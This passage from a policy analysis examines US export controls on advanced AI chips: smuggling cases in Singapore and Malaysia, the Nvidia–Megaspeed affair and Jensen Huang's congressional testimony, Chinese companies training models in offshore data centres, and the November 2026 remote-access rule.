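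These interests help explain why Malaysia's permit rule covers chips leaving the country but not the customers who use chips inside it. The government can show Washington that it is acting against smugglers without turning away Chinese business. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December 2026 that Malaysia would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing.

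Malaysia has gone further than its own law requires. After the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist, Malaysia told the operators of 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with them. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded to the blacklisting by saying that his country would continue its own investigation.

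Singapore had already set out its position on 16 November, the day the United States announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore and three other Southeast Asian countries. Its government called Singapore "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" and said it did not "condone" companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent or violate other countries' laws. It was reviewing the details of the rule with American officials and affected companies. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, quotes both this statement and a Thai vice minister, who promised closer scrutiny of data centres because Thailand did not want to become a transshipment hub. Singapore gives up little by expressing this kind of disapproval, and its police can still limit themselves to cases where someone has broken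 Singaporean law.

### Licences, cooperation or features in the chip?

The clearest American use of Singapore as an example came before the fraud case opened, in a letter of 30 January 2025. In it, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi used the threat of strict licensing to press countries such as Singapore to cooperate. The raids followed four weeks later, but Singapore attributes its investigation to the anonymous tip, so the timing is weak evidence that the threat worked. The Trump administration chose licensing for both Singapore and Malaysia in November 2026, though by then the immediate cause was Megaspeed.

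Licensing addresses the kind of lie Singapore's prosecutors allege, because BIS can question what a buyer says before the servers leave. But licensing still depends on the buyer's answers, and smugglers can switch to other countries. The Taiwanese defendants allegedly used Indonesia, which the new rule covers, and Japan, which it doesn't.

Sponsors of chip tracking introduced the Chip Security Act about ten weeks after the Singapore raids, but they justified it by smuggling in general, so it's hard to separate the effect of this case from that of other reports. Cotton's argument that better security would allow wider sales comes closest to the host governments' goal of keeping their access to American chips.

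The cases give some support for tracking chips' locations. With a record of pings, Singapore's police could have seen when the servers stopped responding from Malaysia, which they have had to seek help abroad to find out. But the pings might not have revealed the first move, from Singapore to Malaysia. Parts of the Malaysian state of Johor, a major data-centre area, are within 30 km of central Singapore, and a signal in fibre covers that distance and back in 0.3 milliseconds. At the 80 km accuracy that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund advertises, a server in Johor could appear to be in Singapore. The method is much better suited to detecting a later move to China.

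Cooperation has the best record of stopping shipments in these cases, thanks to Malaysian customs, but governments do not cooperate reliably. Singapore said on 12 November 2026 that it had sought information from destination countries. The next day Anwar said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about Megaspeed's chips. Both statements could be true if Singapore asked informally or about other companies, but after twenty months of investigation the two governments should not have given such different accounts.

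On 1 December, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He proposed that the United States supply a list of importers, as CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports. Malaysia could collect some of these names itself by requiring import licences, so its lack of information is partly a choice. But an American list would let customs officers compare what a seller reported with what an importer declared. The Chip Security Act's optional record of chips abroad could serve the same purpose, but only if Commerce kept one and shared it with Malaysian customs.

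## How did the Nvidia–Megaspeed affair change the politics in late 2026?

The Nvidia–Megaspeed affair made more Republicans willing to challenge the Trump administration publicly over chip exports. It may not have changed anyone's mind about chip tracking, which the main sponsors had supported long before the affair. Nvidia's account clearly changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

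### What Megaspeed is and how much it bought

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power, so its customers can use Nvidia chips without owning any. *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026) reports that it became an official Nvidia cloud partner in 2023. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called it an obscure offshoot of a Chinese gaming company that took off that year under Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang (hearing transcript in Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026).

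The Associated Press reported that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over roughly two years. Bloomberg's figure, which Van Hollen cited, is at least $4.6 billion and counts the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported. The small difference may come from what each one counts. Both figures cover everything the company acquired, so neither is an estimate of what went to China.

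Neither figure is a count of chips, but prices in other cases can be used to estimate a range. Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas smuggler, paid about $23,000 a chip, and the servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were worth about $50,000 per chip. At those prices, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 90,000 to 200,000 chips. Prosecutors have put a value on some of the servers allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case, but no authority has done so for Megaspeed.

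### What American and Singaporean investigators examined

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to its 17 November joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

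Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into whether companies had made false declarations when buying servers. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS inspection. Police impounded Alice Huang's passport that day. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, so they issued a stern warning and barred her from returning. They did not investigate her for espionage. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation.

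Her role is hard to establish from public accounts. Bragg writes that she resigned soon after Swiftdata acquired Megaspeed in November 2023, but that employees told *The Wall Street Journal* she kept running Megaspeed. The joint statement calls her the chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and holds no position there now, according to the Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*. The company denies breaking any law and has hired outside lawyers to review its conduct. As of 1 December, American prosecutors had announced no charges in the investigation.

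How the case moved from Commerce to Justice is the most disputed part of the story. *The New York Times* reported on 9 November that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed the BIS agents in August 2025 (summarised in Stanciuc 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). Teter reportedly wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow procedure strictly. Some officials thought the contact might taint the case, and Justice asked Commerce to pause its work.

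This account depends mostly on unnamed officials, as Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) points out. A Commerce spokesperson said that the department had followed the rules. The joint statement confirms the transfer but mentions neither an email nor a pause. Kessler's reported reply counts against the idea that he told agents to drop the case, but it does not explain why he would have let a company whose sales were part of the inquiry approach them. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the transfer was meant to protect a criminal case or whether it slowed the case down, especially while the Justice Department has charged nobody.

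### From the first reports to Huang's return

On 29 October 2026 the *Times* reported that China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, had recruited Alice Huang to gather information about Jensen Huang and influence his views on selling chips to China. Beijing denies the allegation. On 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to attend a closed briefing. On 8 November he admitted to an affair with her. He later told senators that it had begun in late 2024 and ended around the turn of 2026, a period that overlaps with the American and Singaporean investigations. He says he never gave her sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy.

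Huang resigned on 12 November, after further press reports about his personal conduct, but Congress kept asking questions. That day Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, backed a Senate investigation into Huang's possible influence on AI and chip policy, according to *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The administration announced the November 2026 rule four days later and issued its joint statement the day after that. In defense of the departments' record, the statement cited 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. Commerce had not yet blacklisted Megaspeed but did so later.

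On 23 November Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring Huang back, after President Trump had personally intervened to secure the decision. The board said senior US officials had given it input and that it was "confident" his return posed no national security risk. *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return* notes that an independent investigation into possible foreign intelligence efforts against Huang was still unfinished. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked who in the government had advised the board and what they had told it. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, opposed Huang's return outright.

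### What Huang told Congress about smuggling

Two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. In his prepared statement he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his position that there was little or no smuggling. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) also quotes Mast's complaint that Huang answered most questions by saying he did not know or could not recall.

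Two days later Huang made the admission in public, when Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked him whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang said he regretfully believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Decoding Fox News. He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell machines to data centres and cloud companies, and that chips are diverted along the way.

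In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This narrow defence covers only what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if a trusted customer had diverted thousands of chips. Huang also wrote that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he had seen recent reports raising more questions.

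Nvidia had been more definite before. *Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing*, published by Punchbowl News, quotes Huang's remark of May 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Prosecutors announced the ALX case three months later. Van Hollen said Huang had claimed in October 2026 to have studied Megaspeed's use of Nvidia's chips and counted every one. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the earlier statements lies. Huang answered, "It was not a lie," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

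Huang can consistently accept that smuggling happens and deny that Megaspeed did it, but his description of Nvidia's checks leaves room for doubt. He told Van Hollen that staff visited sites, compared the chips in the data centres with Nvidia's shipments, and found no evidence to support the claims. He also said that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press and did not know all of them. Nvidia had not yet reached any conclusions about the Blackwell chips reportedly in China. When Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, Huang said that Megaspeed didn't seem to want inspectors "to look at some of the boxes". A count could miss chips in unopened boxes or at an affiliate that Nvidia did not know about.

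Warren also asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. The same day, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. If investigators have never interviewed Huang, that statement is weaker evidence of their innocence, though investigators did ask Nvidia for its sales records in 2025.

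### What he said about tracking chips

Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, software that helps locate its chips. He added that some customers or countries might not accept it (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). This seriously limits voluntary tracking, because buyers who plan to divert chips have the most reason to refuse it.

Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang wrote that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government must work together. He took no position on a tracking mandate in his written statement. Scott pressed him on legislation at the hearing. He said the NDAA should include export-control bills from Dave McCormick,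 Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts, three Republicans on the committee, and that he hoped Huang would fully support such bills.

### Why the affair drew more attention than the criminal cases

The Super Micro indictment of March 2026 gave much more detail about a large smuggling scheme than anyone has given about Megaspeed. Senators Warren and Banks responded by asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's denials had misled officials who approved exports to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* reports that they also wanted to suspend export licences for Nvidia's AI chips to China and its intermediaries. In June Warren invited Huang to a public hearing, but he declined and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's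 headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*.

In November the invitations came from Republican committee chairmen, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said the House committees would subpoena Huang if he did not agree to a date. The reports about Huang and an alleged spy probably caused this shift, rather than any change in the evidence about chips. Bloomberg had reported in 2025 that the United States was investigating Megaspeed for smuggling, but that report did not bring Huang before Congress.

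Part of the difference is that far more people know who Huang is than have heard of Wally Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 13% after Huang resigned, so the story also mattered to people with no interest in export controls. The espionage allegation broadened the story further, because Moolenaar wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence had influenced Huang's views and, through him, American policy. A smuggling case about false labels and fake servers doesn't raise that kind of question about the president's advisers.

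Officials' possible inaction gave Congress something to investigate. Members had less to ask in the Super Micro case because prosecutors had already brought charges. In the Megaspeed case, they could ask who knew about the relationship, who allowed Nvidia's lawyer to contact investigators and why nobody had been charged. Scott promised in his opening statement to find out "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

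The midterms made Republicans freer to press the administration for answers. Their party had just lost badly, and control of Congress was due to change in January. In a television interview recorded on the day of the Senate hearing, Bacon called the election the worst since Watergate and said the result had made Republicans reconsider whether they had been a "rubber stamp" for the administration (ChinaTechNews, *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security*, 2026). His explanation is plausible, but it makes the affair's effect harder to measure. Republicans who wanted to show independence after a defeat could have found another subject, though few other subjects would have let them criticise the White House while sounding tough on China.

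Congress could also respond to the affair through the defence bill, the NDAA. By the day Huang resigned, a package of amendments proposed for the Senate's version already contained requirements for chip security mechanisms. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted more defence spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65%. His estimate covers several bills, so the chance for a tracking requirement alone could be lower.

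### Who changed position?

Huang's return led Republicans to criticise Trump's personal intervention. *Republicans Break With Trump Over Jensen Huang* (Jimison, 2026) called this criticism an unusually vocal break with the president. Several of the most prominent critics repeated their earlier positions on chip legislation.

| Person | Before the affair | During the affair |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Cotton, Republican senator | Introduced the Senate's Chip Security Act in May 2025 | Said Congress would pass it "one way or the other" |
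| John Moolenaar, Republican representative | Co-sponsored the House version | Sought Huang's testimony and called for strong safeguards |
| Elizabeth Warren, Democratic senator | Questioned Huang's denials in March 2026 and invited him to testify in June | Accused him of lying and promised to pass chip bills |
| Tim Scott, Republican senator | Chaired the committee whose Republicans met Huang privately in December 2025 | Called Huang to a public hearing and urged adding chip bills to the NDAA |
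| Jensen Huang | Said there was no evidence of diversion | Said he believed smuggling was happening, but not by Megaspeed |

Scott is the senator most likely to have changed position on chip tracking. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met the committee's Republicans behind closed doors on 3 December 2025, exactly a year before the public hearing, while the industry was lobbying for sales to China. But the meeting doesn't show that Scott opposed chip tracking at the time. There is no clear example yet of a member who opposed it before the affair and supported it afterwards.

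The affair may matter more for members who had never paid much attention to the subject. Political Wire's *The Nvidia Scandal Is Emboldening China Hawks* (2026) quotes *The Wall Street Journal* as saying that it had "awakened Republican hawks and emboldened Democrats". Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, told Huang at the hearing that his support for selling older chips to China was "totally unacceptable". Members like her could help a chip bill pass, or at least make it harder for party leaders to leave one out.

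The two parties still draw different lessons. Warren and Van Hollen emphasised Nvidia's money, including its $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom. Huang said he believed Nvidia had given $1 million to the president's inaugural fund, but denied paying $1 million for a dinner with Trump. Republicans talked more about China and their own duty of oversight. The White House said its policy had been consistent and that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators, not Chinese shell companies. Huang still argues for selling to China. In his statement to the House committees, he said that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei grow.

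### One company and one department?

A sceptic can accept everything that investigators have established and still see no reason to change chips. On this reading, the affair concerns a chief executive's judgment, Nvidia's vetting of one customer and Commerce's handling of one case. The remedies would be stricter rules on contact between companies and investigators, better vetting and closer oversight by Congress. Bacon's main questions fit this reading, since he wanted to know what had gone to China and whether Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, had approved it. The conduct of Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, fits it too. He spent half his time at the hearing praising Huang, then moved to authorise a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear on 17 December. The committee agreed by voice vote.

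The sceptic is right about the pause. Commerce was suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024 without a signal from any chip, and Nvidia stopped selling to it a year later. If officials did slow the case after that, the same officials would have received any location alarms. CSET's proposal for an independent body to run the checks would help only if that body could also make someone act on the results.

But this interpretation is less convincing about the chips themselves. Two years after Commerce opened its inquiry, Nvidia says its counts match, Singapore's police are still trying to trace servers beyond Malaysia, and the Justice Department has published no findings. A record of regular pings could have settled much of this, though not for chips held by unreported affiliates.

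Scott also asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", a question that applies to every seller. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Huang how Nvidia oversaw companies that rent out its chips, including to customers with possible links to China's military. Huang said that knowing the end users was a real problem because "they're not my customers". Location checks would provide only part of that oversight, because they do not detect remote use and Megaspeed's business is renting out computing power.

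## What follows from Chinese companies training on US chips in offshore data centres?

When a company in Shanghai rents Nvidia chips in Jakarta, the chips are at their declared location, so location verification would find nothing wrong. Reports of offshore training are therefore a weak argument for tracking chips and a much better one for checking who uses them and for what. The November 2026 rule mostly takes the second approach, regulating data centres according to their customers.

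### What the reports of 2025 and 2026 established

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Sending so much data over the internet would have been slow and might have attracted attention. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to train a model there and take it back to China. At the usual eight chips per server, they had about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

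The company first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. As sellers began to ask harder questions about end users, it set up a Malaysian company with three local directors. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken local law.

In November 2025 the same newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold them to Aivres, a Californian server company part-owned by the Chinese group Inspur. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, and Indosat's customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and medicine. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with American export controls. This case is the best documented, because the newspaper named a company at every step.

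Two weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that two of the largest Chinese developers were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres. It cited two people with direct knowledge and named the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and TikTok's owner ByteDance, which makes Doubao. The practice had grown since April 2025, when the United States stopped sales of the H20 chip to China. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China. Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

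In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani. Nvidia responded that the export rules allowed companies to build and run clouds outside restricted countries.

Together, these reports make it hard to doubt that Chinese companies train models on American chips abroad, although the accounts of Alibaba and ByteDance rely heavily on unnamed people and the one about Aolani described a plan. The reports give less evidence of how much the practice matters. None states what share of a particular model's training took place offshore, so nobody outside the companies can say how much worse Qwen or Doubao would be without offshore training.

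### Why most of it was lawful

American export controls apply to moving items from one place or person to another. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under this position, a customer who ran a program on someone else's computer received no export as long as they downloaded no controlled code. An Indonesian company could therefore lawfully buy Blackwell chips and rent them to a company that could not lawfully have bought them for use in Shanghai.

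American rules always prohibited some uses, whatever the route. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) lists the prohibited military, military-intelligence and missile uses. In May 2025 BIS warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would train models for such purposes on behalf of a Chinese customer. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

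Under a separate requirement, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the chips are "destined to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*). The Biden administration moved this requirement into its January 2025 rule on worldwide licences. When the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule, some exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* concludes that it effectively returned in its earlier form. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement applied, according to Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026).

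The dispute is largely about what the word "for" means. If a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 chips with one Chinese tenant already lined up, BIS can argue that the chips were for that tenant and therefore needed a licence. An operator that bought chips for general use and found the tenant a year later has a better defence. BIS's guidance in May did not resolve the question. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that the guidance told bona fide data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they need not stop using chips they already had.

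The November rule reopened the question. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". The operators' best evidence is that BIS told the industry for years that selling computing capacity was not an export, and that it describes the control on data centres in the new rule's preamble as a "logical extension of existing controls". An agency does not usually need to extend a control to conduct that the control already covers. BIS can answer that its old opinions were about selling the service, while the 2023 requirement applies to shipping the chips. That answer is plausible for chips bought for a particular Chinese customer but much weaker for other chips.

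### What a location check would and would not add

A ping doesn't identify who is using the chip, so INF Tech's chips in Jakarta could have passed a check every hour. Checking where customers log in from might not help either. The engineers with the suitcases were in Malaysia, next to the servers, working for a company with Malaysian directors.

Offshore training limits what the Chip Security Act could achieve, because it involves no chip diversion. A Chinese developer that can rent 36,000 chips in Malaysia has little reason to smuggle a few hundred. If such rentals remain legal, even a perfect tracking system would mainly stop buyers who insist on having the hardware in China, such as the military or companies with data they cannot send abroad.

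Conversely, if the United States stops Chinese developers from renting chips in offshore data centres, smuggling becomes more valuable to them, and a system for detecting it becomes more useful. Supporters of tracking could emphasise this more. A register of which chips are in which data centre would also help BIS work out how much computing power an operator has available to rent out.

Some would rather not restrict rental, because the chips stay outside China, American companies earn money from them, and an operator can cut off a tenant at an hour's notice, which nobody can do with a server smuggled into Inner Mongolia. But cutting off a tenant is useful only during training, because the finished model is a file that the tenant can take back to China, as the engineers in Malaysia planned to do.

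### Customers, reports and workloads

Checking customers is the most developed alternative, and the United States already requires it for some chip sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would consider applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as the H200, case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one condition is that the buyer has procedures for screening its own customers and preventing unauthorised remote access. As a result, a data centre in China had to promise to screen its remote users, while one in Malaysia needed no licence and so had no such conditions to meet.

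Customer checks are cheap and need no new hardware, but they are only as reliable as the ownership records they use. A clerk who asked the Malaysian company for its papers would have seen three Malaysian directors. Whoever runs the check has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent, and then find out whether the tenant is subletting the chips.

Regular reports from data centres would make such fronts harder to sustain. Each quarter, an operator would tell BIS which customers had used its chips, how many they had used and for how long. A new company with three directors, no products and 2,400 chips running day and night for two months would stand out, regardless of its paperwork. BIS could compare the reports with sales records and the site's electricity use. BIS would still need operators to report honestly and their governments to let them share customer data.

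Neither method reveals what the chips are computing, and an operator may not know either. In principle the hardware could provide evidence. Nvidia's H100 can already produce a signed statement of its identity and the low-level software it is running, but this doesn't show whether the chip is training a language model or simulating the weather. Yonadav Shavit proposed a fuller method in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would later show an inspector a record of the training that reproduced the fingerprints. The inspector could rerun a small part of the training to check the record. The record would be hard to fake, but developers would have to let inspectors near their most valuable secrets, and no government yet requires anything like this.

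Customer checks backed by data-centre reports would mostly be enough for the cases reported so far, because the problem was who the companies were, and anyone with the operator's accounts could see the scale. Workload evidence becomes necessary when the law allows a Chinese customer some uses and forbids others, as the November rule does.

### How the November 2026 rule works

Days before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the department answer its critics. "Long-awaited" suggests that officials had been working on the rule before the Nvidia–Megaspeed affair, so the affair probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea behind it. The rule's text fits the reports of offshore training better than it fits any smuggling case, because smuggling gives no reason to regulate how tenants use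 lawfully installed chips. BIS issued an "interim final" rule, which took effect without prior public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

The first of its two main controls requires a licence to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one.

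The second control depends on who uses the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when an exporter has "knowledge" that chips are going to a data centre that will give significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. This control applies worldwide. The exemption for American companies applies only to the five-country licences, so the cloud company in Johor would still need permission to serve ByteDance on a large scale. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the practice outright.

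"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is equivalent to about 758 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's published figures put an H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and 12,000,000 / 15,824 is about 758. This uses the "dense" speed, which BIS counts for TPP, not the doubled figure that Nvidia often advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

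| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | In whole machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 | 95 servers of 8 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers of 8 |
| GB200 (the rack version of the B200) | 2,500 | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks of 72 |

Four GB200 racks, with 288 chips, fall just under the threshold. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta would be almost eight times the threshold, and the servers in Malaysia would be about three times the threshold if they held H100s.

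A developer could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months without crossing the threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3, which would take 758 chips as fast as an H100 about 153 days, nearly three times as long as DeepSeek needed. Leading models of late 2026 take far more computing power, so a developer could not train one in any useful time while staying under the threshold.

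A customer might try to get more chips by renting 700 at each of several sites. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training one model across several sites requires such close links, so the provision should cover it. The provision may be less effective against a company that trains elsewhere and rents separate clusters only to run copies of the finished model, because the copies don't need to communicate.

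The exception for "commercial recommender systems" is a larger loophole. These systems choose which products or videos to show people, and BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. Alibaba and ByteDance run some of the largest in the world. The same chips can rank videos and later train a language model, and checking the chips' location or the customer's nationality would not reveal the switch. To confine the exception to recommender systems, BIS will need the operator's records of each job or some evidence from the hardware.

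The rule also applies to chips after delivery. American export law treats a change in an item's end use or end user within a country as a transfer. An operator that begins serving a Chinese company above the threshold next year will therefore need a licence, even if it bought the chips long ago from someone else.

Data centres that were already doing so before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a milder threat than prosecution. An operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply, but one that plans only to rent out its current chips until they wear out has much less. Applying by the deadline isn't enough, because the operator must have the licence by then, so a careful company could miss it if BIS is slow.

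The rule also puts pressure on governments. Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and wider licence requirements among the possible consequences. BIS cannot inspect every data centre tenancy in Johor, but the threat of these measures gives Malaysia a reason to do some of the checking itself.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The rule controls shipments and transfers of chips because existing law gives BIS power over those. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could directly regulate a foreign person's access to controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, as it now regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*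 describes the bill as a response to what many see as a gap in BIS's authority.

The bill would not itself ban chip rentals; BIS would still have to write rules specifying which customers, chips and uses needed a licence. Its main value would be legal certainty, because BIS could require a licence for continuing an existing service without having to argue that a chip was "for" a Chinese company when it left the factory. The bill would also apply to much more than AI chips, since many other controlled items can be used over a network.

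The bill could be too narrow because it covers access over a network. The engineers in Malaysia brought their data by air and loaded it on site. If they also ran the training from inside the building, a lawyer could argue that nobody had remote access. The November rule avoids this problem because it depends on whom the data centre serves, however the customer connects.

### How China, the industry and host countries reacted

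China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry's spokesperson was slightly more conciliatory, threatening countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asking for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries complained that the rule departed from understandings between the two governments. President Trump left for China on the day the US Commerce Department announced the rule, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observes that he often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. The protests are consistent with the rule hurting Chinese developers,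 but Beijing objects to most American chip controls, so its tone is weak evidence of how much the rule hurts them.

Investors in Malaysia expected the rule to hurt data-centre companies. Shares in MN Holdings, one of several companies tied to the data-centre boom, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November, the first trading day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Most people could not yet have read the 132-page rule. Companies there wanted clearer guidance, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). Morrison Foerster advised its clients to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together. It also advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

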